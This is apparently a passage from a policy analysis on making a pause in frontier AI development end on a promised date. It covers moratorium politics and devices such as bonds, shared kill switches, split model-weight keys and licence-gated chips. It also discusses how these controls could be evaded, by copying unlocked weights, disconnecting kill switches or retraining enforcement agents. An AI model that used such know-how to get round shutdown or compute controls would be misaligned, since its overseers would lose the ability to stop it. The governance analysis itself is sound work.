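The company's second measure has a fixed end. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will leave 14 days between finishing a frontier model and letting it help to develop its successors. Staff can work out when each wait ends, but the next such model starts another. A developer that trained four such models a year would spend 56 days of that year under this restriction.

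The shorter wait may slow AI more than the longer delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project. If Anthropic kept the 14-day rule throughout a period of very rapid progress, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. A restrained actor that compared halts only by their length could badly misjudge how much each would slow its progress.

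Anthropic has stopped releasing new frontier models widely until its safeguards against misuse improve. The end of this pause depends on a condition, and the company will decide when it has been met.

Amodei wants Congress to make the research wait law. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could then "increase it substantially". For a developer that makes four frontier models a year, 90-day waits would already cover almost the whole year. The AI Futures Project estimates that such a rule would delay the automation of AI research by about two months, and Lifland would prefer a longer wait.

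The agency's discretion brings back the problem of trust. Amodei notes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the agency could double the wait for one company's model but not a rival's, it could legally wipe out that company's lead.

The discretion has a purpose, though, because 90 days might be too short for a dangerous model, and a company could challenge the agency in court. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have so far been received coolly outside Anthropic.

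### Ten years, five years, none

Some members of Congress want to go much further than Amodei. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and also outlaw superintelligence, according to a November article in Reason magazine. An end date that applied only to the pause would do little to reassure a company whose investors were funding superintelligence, because the ban would still apply after the pause ended.

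Congress has already bargained over the length of one AI moratorium, although that one would have restrained regulators rather than developers. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that companies could not cope with fifty different sets of rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband.

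Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, was among those who objected. Her state had passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the term to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and on the use of people's names and likenesses.

The compromise lasted about a day. Critics pointed out that even the exempted laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn withdrew her support, saying the measure could let technology companies go on exploiting children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

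Halving the term, together with the exemptions, helped win over an opponent until she looked at the exemptions more closely. Her main concern was what companies could do during the five years, and a promise that states could act again in 2030 did not address it. She wanted Congress to pass federal protections before it suspended the states' laws.

The final vote overstates the opposition, since Cruz and other supporters voted to remove the moratorium once it was clear they had lost. The vote also can't show how much the moratorium's length mattered, because negotiators changed the length and the exemptions together. The states had no vote, but they had influential allies, including seventeen Republican governors who had urged congressional leaders to drop the measure.

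In December 2025 President Trump pursued the same aim another way, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A state that had accepted the five-year compromise might still have faced those lawsuits after the five years ended.

### What the affected sides want

Companies have talked more about their rivals than about end dates. Anthropic's conditions for supporting a pause, which Fortune (2026) reported in June, concern what its rivals do, not how long the pause would last.

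According to Scientific American, Anthropic offered arms control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. The main one, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1987, had no end date. It ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in the same article, doubts that Anthropic really wants to slow down. If he is right, the company may have chosen conditions that it expects its rivals never to meet, and an end date would not change its position on a pause. Amodei's objections to a pause don't depend on its length either. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can build it safely.

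Critics pay much more attention to how a halt would end. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023 that a pause could become indefinite even if its supporters intended it to be temporary. Dean Ball raised a similar concern when he asked who would decide that developers had met a safety goal. A believable end date would answer both concerns. It would not satisfy Yudkowsky, who complained in 2023 that the proposed pause was too short.

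None of these critics runs a frontier laboratory or a government, so their arguments are weak evidence of what would persuade the actors restrained by a halt. The companies' silence about dates is also weak evidence, because nobody has seriously offered them a halt with a fixed end date.

Chinese views are harder to establish. Zeng Yi, an AI researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the 2023 letter, but China's developers kept working, as America's did. Much of the debate about what Beijing would accept is guesswork by people outside China. Astral Codex Ten suggests that China might welcome a deal because it is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is less certain. It estimates that the United States leads by about eight months in AI models, but China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else,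 so its leaders may not believe they need rescuing.

These two guesses have opposite implications for an end date. If China's leaders expect to overtake the United States, they lose a great deal from a long halt, and a firm end date is valuable to them. If they expect to fall further behind, the halt protects them, and the Americans start to widen their lead again when it ends. An American president could therefore offer an early end date as a concession and find that Beijing wanted a later one.

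Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it was serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. China would have a reason to prolong the talks, since it could catch up while they lasted. Announcing an end date for the American pause could discourage this, but the date would then serve as a threat to China rather than an assurance.

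## Ways to make the end date binding

Most current plans let the power holder decide when a halt ends. Legal, financial and technical devices could take that decision away from the power holder or increase the penalty for breaking a promised end date. Nobody has tried any of them on an AI halt, and few were designed to enforce an end date.

The earlier example of three possible leads can be used to test these devices. A power holder three years ahead gains 30 by extending the halt and expects a penalty of 20, so a device must raise the penalty or reduce the gain by at least 10. A power holder with a complete lead gains only 10 but expects a penalty of 1.5, which leaves a gap of 8.5. This gap is smaller but harder to close, because hardly anyone can still take anything from a power holder that strong.

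### Consent to renewal

A treaty could provide that the halt ends on 1 January 2032 unless every restrained state agrees to renew it, so that the power holder could not extend the halt by outvoting the states it restrains.

In the earlier case of a power holder that usually follows its safety experts, the baseline state had only a 58% chance of release, mainly because there was a 40% chance that the experts would still see a danger. Suppose the state can veto renewal, and the power holder respects a veto nine times out of ten. The state then has at least a 90% chance of release if it wants it. This is above the 64% it needs, so it accepts the halt.

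The veto also makes a dangerous restart more likely. Without it, the halt had a 4% chance of ending while the experts still saw a danger. If the state vetoes half of the renewals the experts want, the chance rises to about 20%. The state might veto a renewal because it distrusts the experts or thinks it is about to take the lead. It might also be holding out for payment, since a frightened power holder would give a great deal to avoid a restart.

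More vetoes make a justified renewal harder still. Suppose ten restrained states each have an independent 80% chance of agreeing to one. The chance that all ten agree is only 11%, but the chance that at least seven agree is 88%. Requiring only seven votes would therefore make a justified renewal much more likely to pass, but the power holder could win over seven states with favours and keep the other three under the halt indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, see a similar problem in voting on rules built into AI chips. A large enough majority could slow down a type of chip that mainly one country uses, so they expect major states to insist on a veto.

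The parties could limit the damage by deciding in advance what happens after a refusal. For instance, the cap might rise to an intermediate level for a year instead of disappearing. The restrained state would get part of what it was promised, and the power holder would have another year to show that the danger was real.

These measures do little against a power holder with a complete lead. It can keep its inspectors and sanctions in place without a legal basis, and a treaty adds nothing to the expected penalty unless somebody can punish the breach.

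### Hostages and bonds

A bond makes the power holder forfeit something if it breaks its promise. The economist Oliver Williamson set out the theory in *Credible Commitments* (1983), which is about ordinary trade. A manufacturer may have to buy specialised equipment to serve a single customer that could later cancel its order. If the customer hands over a hostage, meaning something it will lose by cancelling, the manufacturer can invest more safely. Demanding a hostage also helps screen out customers who expect to cancel.

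Williamson warned that whoever holds a hostage may be tempted to keep it. A king who loves two daughters equally should therefore offer the less beautiful one, because her captor will have less reason to falsely claim that the king broke the agreement.

With a three-year lead, the power holder would keep the date if extending the halt meant certainly losing a bond of 10, or a 90% chance of losing a bond of about 11. With a complete lead, where the bond is held matters more than its size. A bond of about 9.4 is enough if the power holder has a 90% chance of losing it, but the bond has to be worth 85 if the power holder can seize it back nine times out of ten.

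Shares in the AGI project are convenient but weak collateral for an end date. Under MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought, a country outside the project loses its equity and its access to models if it trains a forbidden model. Only the restrained countries have put up collateral in this way. The United States could put part of its 52% into escrow, to pass to those countries if the cap was still in force after a set date. But if the project's assets and the courts with jurisdiction over it were mostly American, the United States could refuse to recognise the transfer.

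Chips stored abroad are harder to take back. The power holder could place a large stock of them in a restrained state in 2027 and agree to forfeit them if the halt continued past its end date. But the restrained state would then have the means to break the halt early and a strong incentive to claim that the power holder had broken its word first. Following Williamson's advice, the power holder should offer chips that the restrained state can destroy but not use.

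A bond has a large advantage over a veto if the danger remains, because a frightened power holder can give up the bond and continue the halt. If the bond consists of money or shares, the restrained state also gets some compensation. The baseline state loses 10 a year, so a payment of 10 for each extra year would leave it no worse off than if the halt had ended. A selfish power holder could also buy extra years, but it would have to pay the full cost of each one.

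### Shared control of the leading project

MacAskill's draft also includes safeguards against the United States seizing the AGI project. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt its model weights and give each founder a part. Unlocking them would require the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine.

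Four founders could therefore keep a finished model locked. If the project refused to replace its interim terms on time, they could keep new models locked until it did. The countries outside the project that most need the reassurance would hold neither a switch nor a part of the weights. To give them some control over the end date, the founders would have to let them hold at least four of nine parts, which the United States would probably resist.

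The United States might also get around these controls. A model has to be unlocked to be useful, and someone who controls the building where it is running may be able to copy it. American forces could disconnect the kill switches at data centres on American soil and keep half the project's computing power. Doing the same in the Netherlands or Japan would be harder, at least until the project had produced AI systems that could help them.

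Kill switches also create a risk of accidents. MacAskill's draft doesn't specify whether one founder could use them alone. If each of the nine could, and each had an independent 2% chance a year of doing so through error, panic or a change of government, the chance of a shutdown would be about 17% a year and 60% over five years. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce that risk but also make the threat easier to defeat.

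Shared control is fairly safe if the danger remains on the end date, because the same switches and keys can stop a reckless project. But they can't stop a developer outside the project who is free to resume work once the halt ends.

### Threats against computing power

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that states deter any bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. *AI 2040: Plan A* builds a version of this threat into the chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, explains in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that new American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and new Chinese chips would need a code from the United States. In case somebody hacked the codes, the United States would also build its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build its own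 in a country such as Canada.

This threat is meant to stop a country from breaking the deal by racing towards superintelligence, but it could also support an end date. If one country tried to extend a mutual halt past 2032 by withholding its codes, the other could withhold codes too. If the first country would lose 60 from having its new data centres shut down and gain 30 from the extension, it would let the halt end.

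But if the first country depends less on AI and would lose only 20, it gains by shutting down both sides. The author's comment under *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises this objection. China might decide that it needed computing power less than the United States did, and destroy everyone's to get ahead. China might in turn fear that an unstable American president would use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI. Leaders on both sides would foresee these possibilities and might refuse to sign.

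Kokotajlo answers this kind of worry by arguing that destroying computing power should severely harm the country that does it, so that governments don't threaten each other's data centres over something like a tariff. He expects them to use the threat only to prevent something they fear even more than losing their own data centres, and to settle smaller disputes by ordinary diplomacy.

This is a reasonable answer for tariffs, but it doesn't cover a country that expects to lose much less than its rival. The large loss from retaliating also makes the threat useless against small breaches. The baseline state loses about 2.5 from a 90-day extension. If it would lose 60 by retaliating, nobody will believe the threat, and the power holder can keep adding 90 days.

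Even a serious breach might go unpunished. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the main worry is that a betrayed country would have to either punish its rival and lose its own data centres along with the rival's, or do nothing and lose nothing. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation stops countries from striking first. Under Plan A, the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat.

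China would have a particular reason to hold back. By 2040 in the scenario, it has a bit more than half as much computing power as the United States. Both countries also keep older chips in storage that the other cannot reach. After mutual destruction, only these would remain, and China would have a tenth as much computing power as the United States. The United States might also have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism before it broke the deal.

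Forethought suggests that AI systems could eventually carry out the punishment without asking a human. This is frightening if they have to judge whether an AI project has become dangerous. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while experts would argue over whether a dangerous AI project was under way. A missed end date would be easier to detect, so punishing it automatically should lead to fewer mistakes. An automatic penalty would still be a poor response to a delayed export licence, or to an extension that both sides wanted but forgot to register.

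Plan A also lets computing power grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, which makes any sudden end to the restrictions more dangerous. On Forethought's reading of the plan's estimates, a runaway improvement in AI software starting in 2033 would happen 25 times faster than one starting in 2030. Letting a restrained state add chips during a halt limits its loss of position, but if the restrictions were wrongly judged safe to lift on the end date, there would be much less time to react.

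### Chips that need permission to run

A power holder could enforce a halt through the chips. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) describes chips that work only with a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such licences in its design for a global "pause button", along with limits on how much computation a chip may perform.

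Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a detailed design. Thousands of small circuits called security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls some operation that the chip cannot do without. The licence for a block works as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip's use.
2. The authoriser signs the number with a secret key and sends it back as a licence.
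3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if it matches, adds to its usage allowance.
4. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

Anyone trying to use the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would take up only about half a percent of a chip like the H100.

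To enforce a halt, the authoriser could send licences only to data centres that inspectors had checked. In Petrie's design, chips stop when they receive no licence, because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip hidden in a shielded building. This default is sensible for enforcement but bad for an end date, because a power holder with the secret key can prolong the halt by withholding licences.

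The parties could design the licences to release the chips instead. In principle, the power holder could sign the licences for 2032 in 2027 and leave them with a neutral country. Petrie's main design rules this out, because a licence has to match a random number that the chip has not yet generated. He also describes a variant in which each block numbers its licences in order, so the authoriser would know the numbers in advance. But the block would accept such a licence in any year, so the neutral country would have to keep the licences safe until 2032. It would also need a large stock, since the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power.

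A clock on the chip could make the end date binding without a neutral country. Aarne and Petrie propose chips whose rules expire after a set time, such as three months. If no new rules arrive, the chip locks or falls back on a more restrictive set. A designer could reverse this, so that the chip becomes unrestricted when its rules expire. The restrained state would then have a reason to make the clock run fast, and inspectors would have to check for that.

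The table compares four ways to arrange the release, assuming that in the second and third the restrained state is one of the countries whose signatures count ("approvers").

| Who has to sign for the chips to run freely after the date | If nobody signs | Who can prolong the halt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The power holder | Chips stop | The power holder | The date depends on its goodwill |
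| Every approver | Chips stop | Any approver | One country can hold the others to ransom |
| Any one approver | Chips stop | No single country | The restrained state can free itself early unless the chip also checks the date |
| Nobody, because a clock releases the chips | Chips run freely | Nobody, without altering the chips | The release goes ahead even if everyone sees a danger |

A veto protects a restrained state only if the chips run by default. Under the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, all approvers must sign new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones. If the old rules contain the halt, a majority can keep extending it. If the restrained state somehow blocks the extension, its chips lock completely, and it is worse off.

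Aarne and Petrie describe another danger in giving every approver a veto. A country that had secretly freed its own chips could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to sign for them. They also consider a "ratchet", under which rules can only become looser. This would stop a power holder from tightening the halt, but would also prevent governments from responding to a newly discovered danger.

The best arrangement for an end date may be a clock that releases the chips unless every approver signs a renewal. This builds the consent clause into hardware and has the same drawback: one state can end a halt that is still needed by refusing to sign. However, the hardware makes that veto harder to ignore. A power holder can disobey a treaty clause by giving its officials an order, but to override the chips it would have to break into thousands of circuits in a building that the restrained state controls.

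The power holder could still bomb the data centre or refuse to sell the state new chips. A state that can make its own chips has some protection against a refusal, since it could gradually leave the arrangement by producing chips without the security blocks.

The secret keys need protection too. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate to use them, and storing backups in different countries. If someone destroyed every copy, the chips would never work again, so a power holder with the only copies could quickly make the halt permanent for every existing chip. Petrie leaves open who should authorise the chips, but mentions national regulators and the members of an international agreement as options.

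### AI systems that guarantee the date

Officials might refuse to enforce an expired halt, but a power holder that relies on AI to run its inspections and weapons no longer needs them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that developers should design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. If the halt expired on 1 January 2032, such agents would stop inspecting the restrained state's data centres the next day and would refuse an order to attack them, because they would no longer have the legal authority to do either.

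In principle, this could work even against a power holder with a complete lead, because it removes the means of extending the halt instead of threatening a penalty. The power holder in that case gains 10 by extending the halt and expects to lose 1.5, so the refusals would have to defeat the attempt at least 85% of the time to deter it.

But the power holder probably trains the agents, and it could retrain them in 2031. It could also pass a law that extends the halt. The agents would then have to decide whether a domestic law overrides a treaty, and in many countries it can. A restrained state would want to inspect how the power holder had trained its agents, check that they had no secret loyalties, and keep checking until the end date, but few militaries would allow that.

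If the danger remained on the end date, law-following agents would refuse to enforce even a justified extension unless the parties had lawfully agreed to one. An emergency clause would solve that problem, but a selfish power holder could also use it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could let an institution keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years or more. Human institutions drift because people die, change their minds and disagree about what the founders meant. An AI system's software can be copied exactly and protected against errors. If a dispute arose over a founding document, the institution could restart a stored copy of the original system and ask it. If most of the world's economic and military powers gave such an institution enough force to defend itself, nobody could easily overturn it.

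A promise to end a halt has to last only five years, so this kind of durability would be more than enough. Plan A contains a similar idea. In its scenario, according to Astral Codex Ten, governments hand control of their most dangerous powers to AI systems in about 2040, once they are confident the systems are safe. Human leaders keep making policy, but if one tried to launch nuclear weapons in a coup, the AI would refuse. A system like that could hold the keys to every licensed chip and release them on the promised day.

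If the halt works, an AI guarantor may not exist by the time the parties need it. The guarantor would have to be both advanced and safe, and the halt exists because nobody yet knows how to build very advanced AI safely. If the power holder exempts itself and builds one, the restrained states will have to trust a guarantor that their rival made. The same technology could also lock in a permanent halt as firmly as a promised end date.

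### Releasing the halt in stages

The parties could end the halt gradually, for example by raising the cap in four equal steps between 2029 and 2032, so that neither side has to risk everything on one day. This may not change the power holder's decision at all, even though it sounds safer for the restrained state.

Suppose full control is worth 100 to the power holder, and that others can impose a penalty of 30 if it breaks its promise, whenever it does so. With a single end date, it gains 70 by reneging. With four steps, each gives up control worth 25. That is less than the penalty, so a short-sighted power holder would take every step. One that looks ahead would compare everything it still controls with the penalty:

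| Step due | Control still held | Gain from reneging now | Best it can do by taking the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 70 | 45 |
| Second | 75 | 45 | 20 |
| Third | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Fourth | 25 | −5 | 0 |

The state that made the promise would take the fourth step if it got there. But it does better by reneging at the third, better still at the second, and best at the first, where it gains 70, the same as with a single date. The restrained state would learn earlier that the promise was worthless, which helps somewhat if it can still resist.

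Staging can work if the restrained state gives something in return for each step. In this example, a payment of just over 17.5 per step would be enough, because the power holder would lose four future payments by reneging at the start. The payments total about 70, the same amount needed to buy compliance with a single date, but the restrained state risks less because it never hands over more than a quarter of the money at once. It could also offer something other than money, such as access for inspectors or a supply of components.

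A step can also reveal what the power holder intends. Suppose the baseline state thinks the power holder is equally likely to be sincere or selfish. A sincere power holder always takes the first step, and a selfish one takes it half the time to keep up appearances. After seeing the step, the state should put the chance that the power holder is sincere at 67%, just above the 64% it needs. If a selfish power holder would take the step 60% of the time, the chance is only 62.5%, and the state should still resist. A first step that gives up little is therefore very weak evidence of sincerity, because a selfish power holder can easily take it too.

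Steps may also strengthen whoever can punish a breach. If the first step gave the restrained states chips or control over some of the keys, the penalty for breaking the promise later might rise from 30 to 80. What the power holder still held would be worth only 75, so it would take the remaining steps rather than face the penalty. But it would foresee this and prefer to renege at the first step. The restrained states would therefore have to receive those chips or keys when they accepted the halt in 2027, while the power holder still needed their consent.

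Raising the cap in stages is one of the less harmful ways to make the end date binding if the danger hasn't passed by then. Each increase lets researchers study slightly more capable systems, and the parties can agree to stop at the level they have reached. With a single end date, they would not get this warning before the whole cap was lifted.

### Acting before the gap opens

Most of these devices require the power holder's agreement, so the restrained states have to obtain them while the power holder still has a reason to agree. In the earlier example of a sincere promise that fails, the power holder gets 60 from a halt that ends on time and 20 if the other state resists, so in 2027 it gains 40 by accepting a binding device. If it has a complete lead by 2032, it has little resistance to fear and nothing to gain by accepting one.

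Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to see this. They may use their military and economic leverage early to demand a guarantee that the balance of power won't change. The leading state would much rather promise only to respect their sovereignty, because it could then keep pulling ahead. A lagging state that accepted this weaker promise might later face weapons that nobody had thought to prohibit, and have little left to bargain with.

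The devices must also keep working after the gap has opened, when the power holder may want to dismantle them. A bond held abroad is safer than one held in the power holder's own banks, but not if the power holder can defeat any army. Chips that the restrained state already has are safer than a promise to deliver some later.

Hardware takes the longest to arrange. Petrie's security blocks have to be designed into a chip, and the manufacturer fixes the public keys in the circuitry. If a halt began in January 2027, inspectors would have to enforce it on older chips until new ones replaced them. The parties would also need to agree on who held the secret keys before the first new chip went into production, because they could not change the matching public keys afterwards.
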